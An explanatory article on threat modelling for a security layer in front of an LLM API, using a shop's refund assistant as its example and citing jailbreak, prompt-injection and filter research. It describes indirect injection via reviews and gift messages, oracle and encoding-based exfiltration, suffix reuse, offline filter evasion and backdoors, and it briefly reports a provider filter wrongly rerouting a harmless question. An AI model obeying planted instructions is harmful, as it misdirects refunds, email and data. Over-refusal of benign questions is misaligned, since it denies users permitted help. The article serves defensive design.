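# Threat Modelling for a Security Layer in Front of an LLM API: Jailbreak, Instruction Hijacking, Data Disclosure and Cost-Based Denial of Service

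## The system being defended and the parts of a threat model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Many companies that build services on an LLM send text over the internet to a provider, a company that hosts the model and sells access to it, and receive text back. The two companies' software exchanges these messages through an application programming interface (API). The operator is the company that builds the service and pays the provider, such as an online shop whose support assistant answers customers and can issue refunds.

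Many operators put a security layer between their users and the model. This is software that can inspect, change, block or log what passes in either direction. Before building one, an operator needs a threat model, which is a written statement of what attackers want, what they can do and what the layer should stop. Attackers may want content that the rules forbid (jailbreak). Others want the model to act on their instructions, especially by using the operator's software without permission (instruction hijacking), or want information they have no right to see (data disclosure). Some only want to run up the bill or slow the service down (cost-based denial of service).

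### The path of one request

A customer of the shop writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The message first reaches the security layer, where the operator's software can check which account sent it, how many messages that account has sent in the last minute, and what the text contains. If the message breaks no rule, the layer passes it to the shop's application.

The application then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for this answer. The system prompt usually comes first, with the operator's standing instructions on tone, topics to avoid and when a refund is due. The earlier messages of the conversation follow. The application also searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question, such as the returns policy or other customers' reviews of the kettle, and adds them. This step is called retrieval, and the whole arrangement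 is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application also adds the customer's new message and short descriptions of the functions the model may request. It sends nothing to the provider until the context is assembled.

The model can only produce text, so it cannot issue a refund itself. Instead it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and ordinary software carries it out. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a guide from a maker of security-testing tools, describes the usual sequence. The application sends the prompt, and the model returns the arguments for a function. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, and the model summarises the outcome for the user. For the kettle, one call might look up the order and a second might issue the refund, so the model runs three times for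 one message. Because the customer sees none of this, PortSwigger recommends a confirmation step before the function runs.

Each run of the model costs money. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, stresses that chat models do nothing except continue a sequence of tokens. The model computes one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until it produces an end marker or hits a limit. That is why answers appear gradually in a chat window, and why a long answer takes more computing than a short one. Providers normally charge per token for both the input context and the output, usually at a higher rate for output. When a customer asks for a very long answer, the operator pays the whole extra charge.

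The answer passes through the security layer once more on its way back, and the customer reads that the refund is coming.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Some parts of the context deserve much more trust than others. The operator wrote the system prompt, while a stranger may have written the review of the kettle. Nothing enforces that difference once the text reaches the model. In the chat templates that Hugging Face documents, the developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and a template converts the list into a single sequence of tokens, often with control tokens to mark who is speaking. Training teaches the model to give these markers weight, but they are tokens like the rest and cannot stop a sentence in a review from influencing the next token as an instruction would.

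*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the authority each role should have: system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool results as information rather than commands. The paper finds that models infer a text's source largely from its style, even when the role marker indicates a different source.

Prompt injection, the technique of placing instructions in a model's input, may never have a complete cure, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database engine executes it as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that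 the engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model can't keep the two apart in this way because it only predicts the next token. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can manipulate it into using. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

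A model can mistake data for instructions even when there is no attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) simulated an email client in which the model was told to summarise messages and not to follow any instructions in them. When a message about a team-building event asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, the model generated a call to send one.

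They also define what separation would mean. Let *s* be a task, *d* the data for it and *x* a short extra instruction, the probe. Write *g*(instructions, data) for the distribution of outputs that the model gives for those two inputs. The separation score is then the average, over many such triples, of

D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

where D measures how far two distributions differ. The probe sits among the data in the first term and among the instructions in the second. A model that merely joins its two inputs together gives the same output both times and scores zero, while one that never executes data should score high. Since nobody can compute this directly, Zverev and colleagues use probes with telltale answers. The task might be to judge the mood of a paragraph into which someone has slipped the question of what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" turns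 up in the answer, the model has executed its data. An operator can run this test on a rented model, since it needs only the outputs.

Newer measurements show that models differ widely in how well they distinguish between instructions of different rank. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), written by employees of the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, set such instructions against each other in 32 model configurations. Compliance with the higher-ranking instruction averaged 84.6% when a user's request contradicted the system prompt, and 69.6% when the contradiction came from text inside a tool result. On the tool-result tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. A detailed warning in the system prompt about untrusted tool text raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2% but left the Qwen model's score unchanged. The perfect score is good evidence that training can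 help a great deal, but weaker evidence of safety, because the scenarios came from templates with four ways of presenting the injected instruction, and no attacker adjusted the wording after a failure.

Putting a rule in the system prompt does not reliably make it override later instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied only how they were delivered to 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Among replies that followed either instruction, 72 to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23 to 63% did when they were in separate messages. An operator's instruction at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in all 24 Qwen configurations, but won most of them on OpenAI's gpt-oss models when it had any effect.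 The conflicts were over matters such as the spelling of field names, so these figures do not estimate how often attacks would succeed. But an operator who assumes that a rule in the system prompt will prevail is relying on behaviour specific to one model family.

Could better training close the gap altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not. Imagine an observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

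½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sources never produce overlapping representations and 0 if their distributions are identical. Any overlap leaves some error. Untrusted text also enters the computation that yields refusals and tool calls, and a finite amount of training cannot certify the model against the unlimited ways of encoding the same request.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens, since "refund" has the same vector whoever typed it. But Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that it persists in the deeper layers, where the model has combined each token with its surroundings. The result rules out a guarantee of zero errors, but the error rate may still be tiny. It also does not cover systems where separate software, outside the model, decides whether a tool call goes ahead. This exemption matters to anyone building a security layer, though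 a filter that is itself a language model would presumably not qualify, because it reads the untrusted text in much the same way.

Some researchers try to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens, so the same word enters the model with a different vector as data than as an instruction. Another design, StruQ, sends prompts and data through separate channels to a specially trained model. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that an operator who rents a closed model through an API can neither retrain it nor change its interface. On its side of the API, such an operator is left with delimiters, role labels and written warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers useful practice but not a hard security boundary. The operator therefore has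 to enforce its rules outside the model.

### What a security layer can do

*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca et al., 2026) gives a fairly complete list of the actions such a layer can take. The layer can allow a message, block it, redact part of it, such as a telephone number, or redirect the user to a safe reply or another workflow. It can also alert staff without interfering, or cut off a stream in the middle of an answer. It can take the same actions on tool calls and their results. Streaming limits some of these actions, because the layer can't withdraw text the customer has already read, and holding text back for inspection delays the answer for everyone.

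Logging can help defenders detect attacks, though it doesn't block them. David C notes that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls in the log may reveal it before it succeeds.

Safety training is separate from the security layer, although both can lead to a refusal. The provider trains the model, which changes its weights and makes some answers less likely for every operator that rents it. That training cannot include the fact that a particular customer bought only one kettle. The layer can apply a rule based on that fact, and do so the same way every time, but with a rented model it has access only to text and tool calls, not to the computation between them. This division of labour fits a statement by Steve Wilson, founder of the top ten list of risks for LLM applications published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open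 community. In the announcement of the list's latest edition, he advises assuming that the AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

A web application firewall is not enough either. It inspects web traffic for structural signs of attack, such as database commands in a form field, but a jailbreak can be a well-formed request in polite English. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues add that such firewalls judge each request alone, while an attack on a chat service may build up over many harmless-looking turns. They work for NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI systems, and they overstate the contrast a little, since many web firewalls count requests and track sessions. The shop still needs such a firewall for its ordinary web traffic.

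### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with the assets, which are what the operator could lose: customer records, the ability to move money, and the monthly budget with the provider. It then describes the attackers and their goals, access and channels. Access is what an attacker can reach. With black-box access, the usual case for a public chat service, an attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see weights, code or internal states. Channels are the routes by which an attacker's text reaches the system, such as the chat window or a review that is later retrieved.

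A trust boundary is a line where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, and *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) requires validation and authentication of everything that crosses it. The kettle request crosses at least four: when the message enters the layer, when the retrieved passages enter the context, when the tool call reaches the refund software and when the tool's result returns to the context. Untrusted text helped to produce the tool call, so the refund software should trust it no more than a message from an unknown user. This boundary is easy to miss because the call comes from the operator's own model.

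Assumptions are conditions the operator takes as true without defending them, for example that the login system works and that no request can bypass the layer to reach the model. If an assumption fails, the defences that rely on it fail too. Exclusions are threats the operator leaves to someone else, such as a burglary at the data centre. Published threat models, including Schwarz's, define these parts differently.

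The threat model is useful when the operator compares it with the list of controls. Each control must serve a stated goal by making something an attacker wants harder to get. Each goal must have a control, or a named person must have accepted the risk of going without one. If a filter for swear words serves none of the goals, the operator should either write down the missing goal or remove the filter. If nothing limits the length of an answer, someone must either add a limit or agree to pay for long answers.

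STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst asks whether each kind of threat could arise at each component and trust boundary.

### Goal and technique

An attacker could post a review of the kettle with one sentence addressed to the support assistant instead of to shoppers. Weeks later, retrieval might copy the review into the context of another customer's conversation. The attacker could use that sentence to request a refund to their own account, the other customer's address, or an answer that never ends. All three attacks use the same channel, access and technique.

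The three losses differ, and so do the places where the operator can prevent them. The refund software can stop a wrongful refund by checking the order and the payee, whatever the model outputs. The address stays private if the application never puts it into the context, or if the security layer blocks it in the output. A cap on output tokens stops an endless answer but does not prevent the other two losses. A detector that recognised the sentence in the review would help in all three cases, so it is worth having. When it misses the sentence, the operator has only the defences it built against each of the attacker's goals.

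An attacker can also pursue the same goal with different techniques. Someone who wants forbidden content can ask for it outright, wrap the request in a story or spread it over ten messages. Writers in this field often conflate goals and techniques. Schwarz treats direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as near synonyms, while Ye and colleagues count only some jailbreaks as injections. It is clearer to use "jailbreak" for the goal of obtaining forbidden content and "prompt injection" for the technique of planting instructions. Injection is direct if the user types the instructions and indirect if they arrive in other content, like the review.

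## Setting the boundary, the attacker's access and the list of goals

The shop needs to list the parts of its support assistant before it can identify where attackers might reach it. Customers sign in before they use the assistant. For each answer, the application assembles a context from the system prompt, the customer's own orders, and passages retrieved from a store of 50,000 help articles and past support tickets. Some of the stored text comes from outsiders, because customers typed the tickets and a nightly job copies recent product reviews, including the kettle review, into the help articles. The model can call three tools, which look up orders, refund up to $200 per order, and send email. Each account may send ten requests a minute, where a request is one message from the customer, even if the model runs three times to answer it.

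The model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, which is what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon should cost the same from 1 December 2026, when its introductory rates end, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). If an ordinary run reads 5,000 tokens and writes 300, the input costs 2 cents and the output 0.6 cents, so the kettle refund, which takes three runs, costs the shop about 8 cents.

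### Marking the trust boundaries

Besides the four trust boundaries that the kettle request crossed, the full assistant has at least three more.

One boundary is in front of the document store. A ticket or review crosses it when the shop saves the text, perhaps weeks before retrieval picks it up. A check here runs once per document instead of once per answer, but it can't take into account the question the passage will later help answer. Another boundary is between the shop and the provider, since the context carries a customer's orders out of the shop's systems and the reply comes from a machine the shop doesn't run. The last is at the exit, where the answer enters a customer's browser or an email enters someone's inbox. The browser treats the answer as part of the shop's page and may turn text in it into a working link, so text from a stranger's review could carry the shop's authority.

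Vendrell Farreny and colleagues draw similar boundaries between their firewall and the user, the application, the provider, the data stores and the tools. They count streaming channels as a separate boundary because a control there has to act before the answer is complete. Schwarz also draws boundaries between the modules of the defence itself, so that an attacker who gets past one doesn't automatically get past the next. The shop needs such a boundary if, for example, one module translates foreign-language messages and another screens the translation. In *Unvalidated Trust*, the companion paper to Countermind, Schwarz (2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for a component accepting an earlier component's output without checking it. He recommends treating decoded or transformed text as untrusted until it has been classified again.

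### What the attacker can reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US standards institute NIST publishes as AI 100-2, distinguishes four attacker capabilities: sending queries, modifying resources that the model will read, tampering with training data, and changing the model's parameters. An outsider attacking the support assistant has the first two.

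An attacker needs an account to send queries. Anyone with an email address can open one, but an account without a purchase has nothing to refund, so the threat model should specify how many accounts with and without purchases the attacker holds. A per-account limit constrains an attacker only to the extent that accounts are hard to get. One account can send 600 requests an hour, or 14,400 a day, and ten accounts, which would be a modest assumption, can send 144,000 a day.

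The query budget matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in a thousand and a single account working for an hour, the formula gives 45%. Real attempts aren't independent, however. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and repeating a failed message word for word may never work.

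*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, assumes that an attacker sees every refusal and uses it to adjust the next prompt. Of the 34 jailbreak methods it compares, 28 need only black-box access to the target, and 18 of those 28 depend on feedback from it. The shop could make its refusals less informative by giving the same reply whichever rule a message broke, but it can't remove the signal altogether. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, describes "oracle attacks" on services that never show the model's output and return only one of two verdicts. The attacker makes the verdict depend on a piece of hidden text and recovers the text through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every verdict were reliable, a 20-character key drawn from 64 possible symbols would take six questions per character,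 or 120 requests, which one account could send in twelve minutes.

Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. These make an attacker's search much faster, because the attacker can see whether a small change to the prompt made the wanted answer more likely, even if the model still refuses. The support assistant shows customers only text. Customers also can't change the settings that govern how the model picks its tokens, or write the first words of the model's answer, which Xu and colleagues exclude from their threat model too. But an attacker can rent the same model from the same provider and see whatever the provider exposes to paying customers. Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting a black-box attacker practise on a surrogate, another model that stands in for the target. The attacker would then be unfamiliar only with the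 shop's system prompt and security layer.

The attacker can write tickets and reviews. They can't choose when retrieval will select a passage, but they can write one that closely matches a common question. They have no access to training data or model parameters as long as the shop rents an unmodified model. If the shop later trained a model on its past tickets, everyone who had written a ticket would gain some influence over that model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 works on threats and defences, treats continuous learning, the origin of the input and the provenance of the data as design choices with security consequences. The shop should reopen its threat model whenever one of these choices changes.

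### Two meanings of "black-box"

Xu and colleagues define "black-box" separately for attackers and defenders. Both see only the model's inputs and outputs, so a black-box defender can change or block a prompt before the model runs and an answer afterwards. A white-box defender can retrain the model or monitor its internal representations while it runs.

A shop that rents its model has only black-box access to it, whatever access the attacker has, so it cannot use many published defences. Xu and colleagues find that defences based on fine-tuning (further training of the model) dominate the literature. Countermind assumes a black-box attacker, but one of its main controls alters the model's activations during generation, which requires access to the model's internals. The shop therefore cannot tell whether it can use a defence that works "in the black-box setting" until it knows whether the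 phrase refers to the attacker's access or the defender's.

Even so, the shop knows more than its attackers. It can read the whole assembled context, every tool call and the combined logs of all accounts. It can also rewrite the refund software.

Some threat models also use "black-box" to exclude attacks that depend little on what the attacker can see. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) considers only attackers who work through a chat window, and excludes model poisoning and backdoors as grey-box or white-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues separate what an attacker knows from what the attacker controls, which is more accurate here because a person can publish web pages that later enter a provider's training data without seeing the model's weights. If the shop excludes poisoning, the reason should be that the provider has to deal with it.

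Palit and Woods also exclude adversarial suffixes, odd-looking strings that a program finds using the model's gradients, because producing them takes expertise and computing power. They follow earlier research which found that most real attacks on machine learning systems use primitive techniques. That is a fair reason to give such attacks a low priority, but a weak one for leaving them out, because Vassilev and colleagues report that some suffixes found on open-weight models also work on closed ones. An attacker can therefore copy a published suffix without having the expertise to produce one or access to the target model's weights.

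### Schwarz's threat table

The Countermind paper of October 2025 contains a compact threat model for a layer in front of an LLM. Its entries are as follows.

| Part of the threat model | What Schwarz enters |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goals | Policy bypass, or jailbreak: getting harmful or restricted content. Instruction hijacking: overriding the system's instructions to run functions without authorisation, such as tools. Information disclosure: getting sensitive data out of the session, the retrieved context or the model's memory. Denial of service: driving up cost or delay with operations that need a lot of computing. |
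| Attacker's capabilities | Full control over the prompts, images and other inputs they submit. The ability to host malicious content that the model will be told to process. Black-box access through the public API, without internals, weights or secret keys. |
| Attack channels | Direct interaction, with crafted text, images, audio or other formats. Indirect ingestion, through poisoned websites or documents that reach the model by retrieval or tools. The supply chain, through compromised plugins or pre-trained components. |
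| Assumptions | Cryptographic secrets and methods stay safe. The model has ordinary safety training and doesn't withstand sophisticated attacks by itself. Countermind's own components, the operating system and the hardware are intact. Every request path ends at the component that screens non-text inputs, with no privileged route around it. |
| Exclusions | Physical attacks on the hosting infrastructure. Insiders with privileged access to core components. Large network floods that never reach the model's computation. |

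Countermind is a conceptual design by one independent researcher, Schwarz, who outlines an evaluation but reports no results. *Unvalidated Trust* still describes the design as awaiting empirical evaluation. The table is therefore a good checklist for someone else's threat model, but it is not evidence that any defence satisfies the checklist.

The shop can reuse most of the entries, but two parts need more work. Schwarz doesn't specify how many accounts or queries the attacker has or whether refusals are visible, so two testers could follow the table and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. He also counts compromised pre-trained components among the channels while assuming that the model has had ordinary safety training, which might be false if someone had tampered with the model.

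### Deriving the goals from assets

It is safer to derive the attacker's goals from the system being defended than to copy them from a paper, whose list may fit a different system. nccdavid starts from the assets a model can reach, including secrets in its prompt, the functions it can call and the computing power it runs on, and considers all of them vulnerable. He concludes that designers should treat the model itself as a potential attacker and give it nothing they would withhold from one.

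Security engineers traditionally ask who can read each asset (confidentiality), who can change it (integrity), and whether the people entitled to it can use it when they need it (availability). The support assistant has access to customers' orders and other people's tickets, and reading these without permission is the goal of data disclosure. The assistant can also move money and send email in the shop's name, and causing it to do so wrongly is the goal of instruction hijacking. It draws on a monthly budget and a limited capacity to answer, and exhausting either is the goal of cost-based denial of service.

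Jailbreak doesn't follow from these questions, so it has to be added to the list of goals on the basis of the operator's and provider's policies. If a customer persuades the assistant to write a phishing email, the shop's records remain private and correct, and other customers still get their answers. But the shop has lost control over what people use its service for and may lose its reputation or its contract with the provider. The email's victim may never have heard of the shop.

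Published threat models differ most on where jailbreaks fit among the attacker's goals. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth objective for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. Palit and Woods list three goals and treat objectionable content as an attack on integrity. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues list confidentiality, integrity, availability, and compliance with auditability. Their opening example is a jailbreak, but their goals don't clearly cover forbidden content.

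| Goal | Asset at the shop | Vassilev and colleagues | Vendrell Farreny and colleagues | Palit and Woods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Control over what the service is used for | Misuse | No separate goal | Integrity |
| Instruction hijacking | Refunds and outgoing email | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Data disclosure | Orders, tickets, system prompt | Privacy | Confidentiality | Privacy |
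| Cost-based denial of service | Provider budget, response time | Availability | Availability | Availability |

Some of the goals share a name but differ in scope. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' timely access. Running up a large bill overnight without any customer noticing a delay would fall outside that definition, whereas Schwarz mentions cost explicitly. Vassilev and colleagues' privacy objective is wider than the shop's because it includes the model's weights and training data. Their integrity objective covers any output that serves the attacker's purpose, even if no tool runs.

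The shop needs part of that wider meaning of integrity. If the kettle review contains an instruction to send customers to a fake warranty site and the assistant follows it, another customer receives the attacker's message as if it came from the shop, even though no refund is issued and no data leaks. This is instruction hijacking, because the model acted on a stranger's instructions.

The NIST taxonomy also independently supports separating goals from techniques. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four attacker objectives, and explain that some attacks appear several times because one technique can serve different goals.

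### Winning conditions

The threat model has to define a successful attack by something a tester can observe, because a tester can't check whether the assistant is "resistant to jailbreaks".

For forbidden content, Xu and colleagues supply a usable definition. Let *P* be a forbidden request in plain words. The attacker disguises it as T(*P*), and the model M gives the reply *R* = M(T(*P*)). The attack succeeds if

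Judge(*R*, *P*) = true

where the judge, a person or a program, decides whether the reply fulfils the request. The judge compares the reply with the original request because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. The shop should make two adjustments. M should stand for the whole assistant, security layer included, and *R* for the text that actually reached the customer, including anything streamed before the layer cut the answer off. And the shop has to write the list of forbidden requests, from the provider's usage policy and its own. If nobody has forbidden the assistant to write poems, a poem about kettles is no jailbreak.

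Instruction hijacking succeeds if a tool takes an action that the shop's rules don't allow for that account and order. Examples include refunding someone else's order, refunding the same kettle twice, or emailing a recipient the rules don't permit. A tester can check refunds by comparing the refund log with the order database. The $200 limit has to apply per order, since a limit per call would allow several refunds on one expensive item. If the model requests a forbidden refund and the refund software declines it, the attack has failed, though the shop will want to know about the attempt. For the fake warranty site, the tester plants an instruction in a review telling the assistant to mention a unique, harmless phrase. The attack succeeds if the assistant obeys it and the phrase appears in another customer's answer, but not if the assistant merely quotes the review.

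Customers can also lie. Someone who claims that an intact kettle arrived cracked may get a refund that satisfies every rule in the software. A human agent would probably have believed the claim too, so this is ordinary refund fraud, and the shop should assign it to whoever already handles refund fraud.

Data disclosure succeeds if an account holder can read information they aren't entitled to see, wherever it appears. Testers can plant canaries (invented, easily recognised records) in another customer's orders and in restricted tickets, then search for them in answers and emails. The search has to cover altered copies because, as nccdavid points out, an attacker may get the model to spell out a secret letter by letter or encode it. The shop also has to decide whether the system prompt is secret. If it is, the prompt needs a canary too.

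Cost-based denial of service has no natural threshold, so the shop must choose one. It might say that the attacker wins if one account costs more than $5 in a day, or if other customers' waiting time more than doubles. To measure waiting time, Vendrell Farreny and colleagues calculate how much the firewall adds to the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests begin to receive an answer. The shop can make the same comparison with and without an attack. The rate limit can't keep an account under $5 a day, even if the account sends only everyday questions. At 2.6 cents for an ordinary single-run answer, an account that sends the permitted ten questions a minute passes $5 after about 19 minutes and costs $374 over a full day.

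These conditions depend on outcomes, so a new technique doesn't require a new definition of success. They also don't include intent, so a tester who finds a wrongful refund in the log doesn't need to establish whether the customer was malicious.

### Threats outside the four goals

The goals came from the assets the assistant can reach, so the list may omit threats that take another route. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* applies STRIDE to a data flow diagram to look for conventional threats, such as eavesdropping, as well as adversarial and conversational ones. Checklists for LLMs are also appearing. *Why PHANTOM-B?* introduces one as a counterpart to STRIDE, and a talk is scheduled for the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. A checklist can turn up cases missing from the shop's list, but it can't prove that a threat model is complete.

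One such case is theft of the model. In model extraction, an attacker infers the model's parameters or structure from its answers; in distillation, they train a cheaper model to imitate those answers. ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics* mentions a team that extracted part of a production OpenAI model through its public interface for about $20 in queries. Vassilev and colleagues classify extraction under privacy, but the shop's condition for data disclosure covers only what the shop put into the context and the store, so extraction needs its own entry. The entry can be short because the model belongs to the provider, and a thief could query it faster by paying the provider for access than by using a support assistant limited to ten messages a minute. If the shop trained its own model, the entry would matter much more.

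A stolen API key lets a thief send requests straight to the provider at the shop's expense. The loss resembles cost-based denial of service, but the traffic never passes through the security layer, so none of the layer's controls apply. This threat needs its own entry too, with defences such as careful key storage and a spending cap at the provider. The exception is a key written into the system prompt, as in one of nccdavid's examples, because extracting it from the assistant is data disclosure.

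The assistant will sometimes tell a customer that returns are possible for 60 days when the policy allows 30. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their taxonomy when no adversary causes them, and the shop should treat them as a quality problem with its own tests and budget. If an attacker planted the false answer, it falls under instruction hijacking.

Supply-chain attacks reach the system through a library, a plugin or a model that someone has tampered with. The four goals still cover them, since the attacker wants money, data, forbidden content or disruption, but the threat model needs a separate entry for this kind of access. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that a backdoor hidden in a model can persist through further safety training, and a shop that can't inspect the weights couldn't look for one. Ordinary software faults can also leak data without any attack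 on the model. Moia and colleagues note that a problem with an open-source dependency caused ChatGPT to expose active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

The published threat models define insiders differently. Schwarz excludes them, meaning staff with privileged access to core components. The firewall paper by Vendrell Farreny and colleagues includes them, but applies the term to anyone who has signed in and turns malicious, or whose account someone has taken over. At the shop, this second group are customers, and the four goals cover them. An employee who can edit the refund limit needs a separate entry, because the security layer can hardly protect the shop from the people who configure it.

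Network floods, which overwhelm servers with traffic, also need their own entry and usually an owner outside the AI team. Schwarz excludes them, while Vendrell Farreny and colleagues assign them to the outermost layer of their firewall. A flood does its damage before any model runs, unlike a cost attack, which can succeed with a handful of requests.

Finally, the model may do harm without being attacked. It might misread an order number and refund the wrong customer, or email one customer's address to another. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues list agents that run unsafe or endless sequences of tool calls as adversaries, although the label fits poorly if an adversary must have intent. The NIST taxonomy leaves such failures out. The shop should give them a separate entry, but some defences against attacks will also help here, such as the refund software's check of the order and the payee. A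 filter that looks for hostile wording won't catch these failures because they don't involve any.

### Two scoping errors

A threat model with sound goals can still fail if its system diagram misses a route for outsiders' text. Suppose the shop's diagram shows two such routes, the chat window and the document store, and treats order records as the shop's own data. The layer scans chat messages and retrieved passages, and tests through both routes go well. But order records also contain a gift message, which the buyer typed. An attacker can buy a cheap item, send it to another customer's account as a gift and put an instruction in the message. When that customer asks where the parcel is, the order lookup places the unscanned instruction in the model's context.

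nccdavid describes a close relative of this attack, in which the attacker controls one field of the data that accompanies another user's query. It defeats the threat model rather than the scanner, which might have recognised the instruction if anyone had pointed it at the field. The favourable test results remain true of the two routes that the testers knew about. Schwarz's table shows how much depends on this, because his guarantee for non-text inputs holds only if every path ends at the component that screens them. The remedy is to work backwards. Starting from a real assembled context, the shop takes each piece of text in it and asks who could have typed it, through every system it has passed through. Caches belong in this exercise. Schwarz warns in *Unvalidated Trust* that stored text can re-enter processing without a fresh check.

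The other error is to assume that attackers don't know the defence. The shop might buy a filter, test it against a fixed collection of known attacks and find that it stops 99% of them. That figure describes attackers who send old prompts and don't adapt to the responses. Others can learn about the filter by using the service, because the filter's refusals may be worded differently from the model's or arrive faster. They may also be able to obtain a copy. Palit and Woods identified 13 security tools of this kind, four of them open-source. With a copy, an attacker can test a hundred thousand candidate prompts on their own computer and send the shop only one that passes. The limit of ten requests a minute then offers no protection, and the log contains a single unremarkable message.

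Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. The shop's threat model should likewise assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the filter's name and version, and the text of the system prompt, and lacks only passwords, API keys and access to other customers' sessions. If a control works only while its design is secret, the shop should treat it as a way to delay the attacker and add another defence for the goal it was meant to protect.

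## Goal one: obtaining forbidden content (jailbreak)

The support assistant must follow two sets of content rules. The provider's usage policy applies to every company that rents the model and prohibits help with weapons, for example. The shop adds its own rules, such as no legal advice. An answer that breaks either set is a jailbreak, but the provider and the shop have different ways to prevent it.

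### Who can enforce which policy

The provider trains the model to refuse, and it can close an operator's account or run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden) on the same machines as the model. The provider knows about the shop's ban on legal advice only from the system prompt, which the model may fail to follow. Since all the shop's traffic arrives under one API key, the provider can't tell customers apart unless the shop passes an identifier for each. If one customer keeps asking for malware, the provider may cut off the whole shop.

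Only the shop can reliably enforce its own rules. It should also help enforce the provider's rules, because its contract depends on them and it can suspend the one customer responsible.

The protection that a provider's training gives against jailbreaks varies by model. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against ten models from 2023 to 2025, and the average attack success rate ranged from 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% for a small Mistral model. These averages can obscure a model's weakness to a particular attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23.2%, but an attack that hides the request inside an ordinary-looking task succeeded against it 79.5% of the time.

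The provider's filters also affect honest customers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" moved a user of Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model, although the same question later got a normal answer. An operator that rents such a model is affected by the filters' mistakes and can't change their settings.

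### When a jailbreak has succeeded

A jailbreak has to get past the defence and still produce forbidden content. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, write this as a probability. Let *Q* be the attacker's message and *R* the answer the model gives to it. The attacker looks for the *Q* that maximises

Pr[ DEF(*Q*) = Pass and JUDGE(*R*) = true ]

where DEF is the defence's verdict and JUDGE decides whether the answer is harmful. The probability is there because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same message may draw a refusal now and a forbidden answer a minute later.

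Yin and colleagues' defence inspects only the message. The shop may also inspect the answer, and its judge compares that answer with the plain request *P*, so its version is

Pr[ DEF(*Q*, *R*) = Pass and JUDGE(*R*, *P*) = true ]

The second half of the condition matters because a disguise that fools the filter often damages the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly. When the researchers wrapped the questions in two attacks that had beaten an earlier filter, accuracy fell to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find disguises that do less damage.

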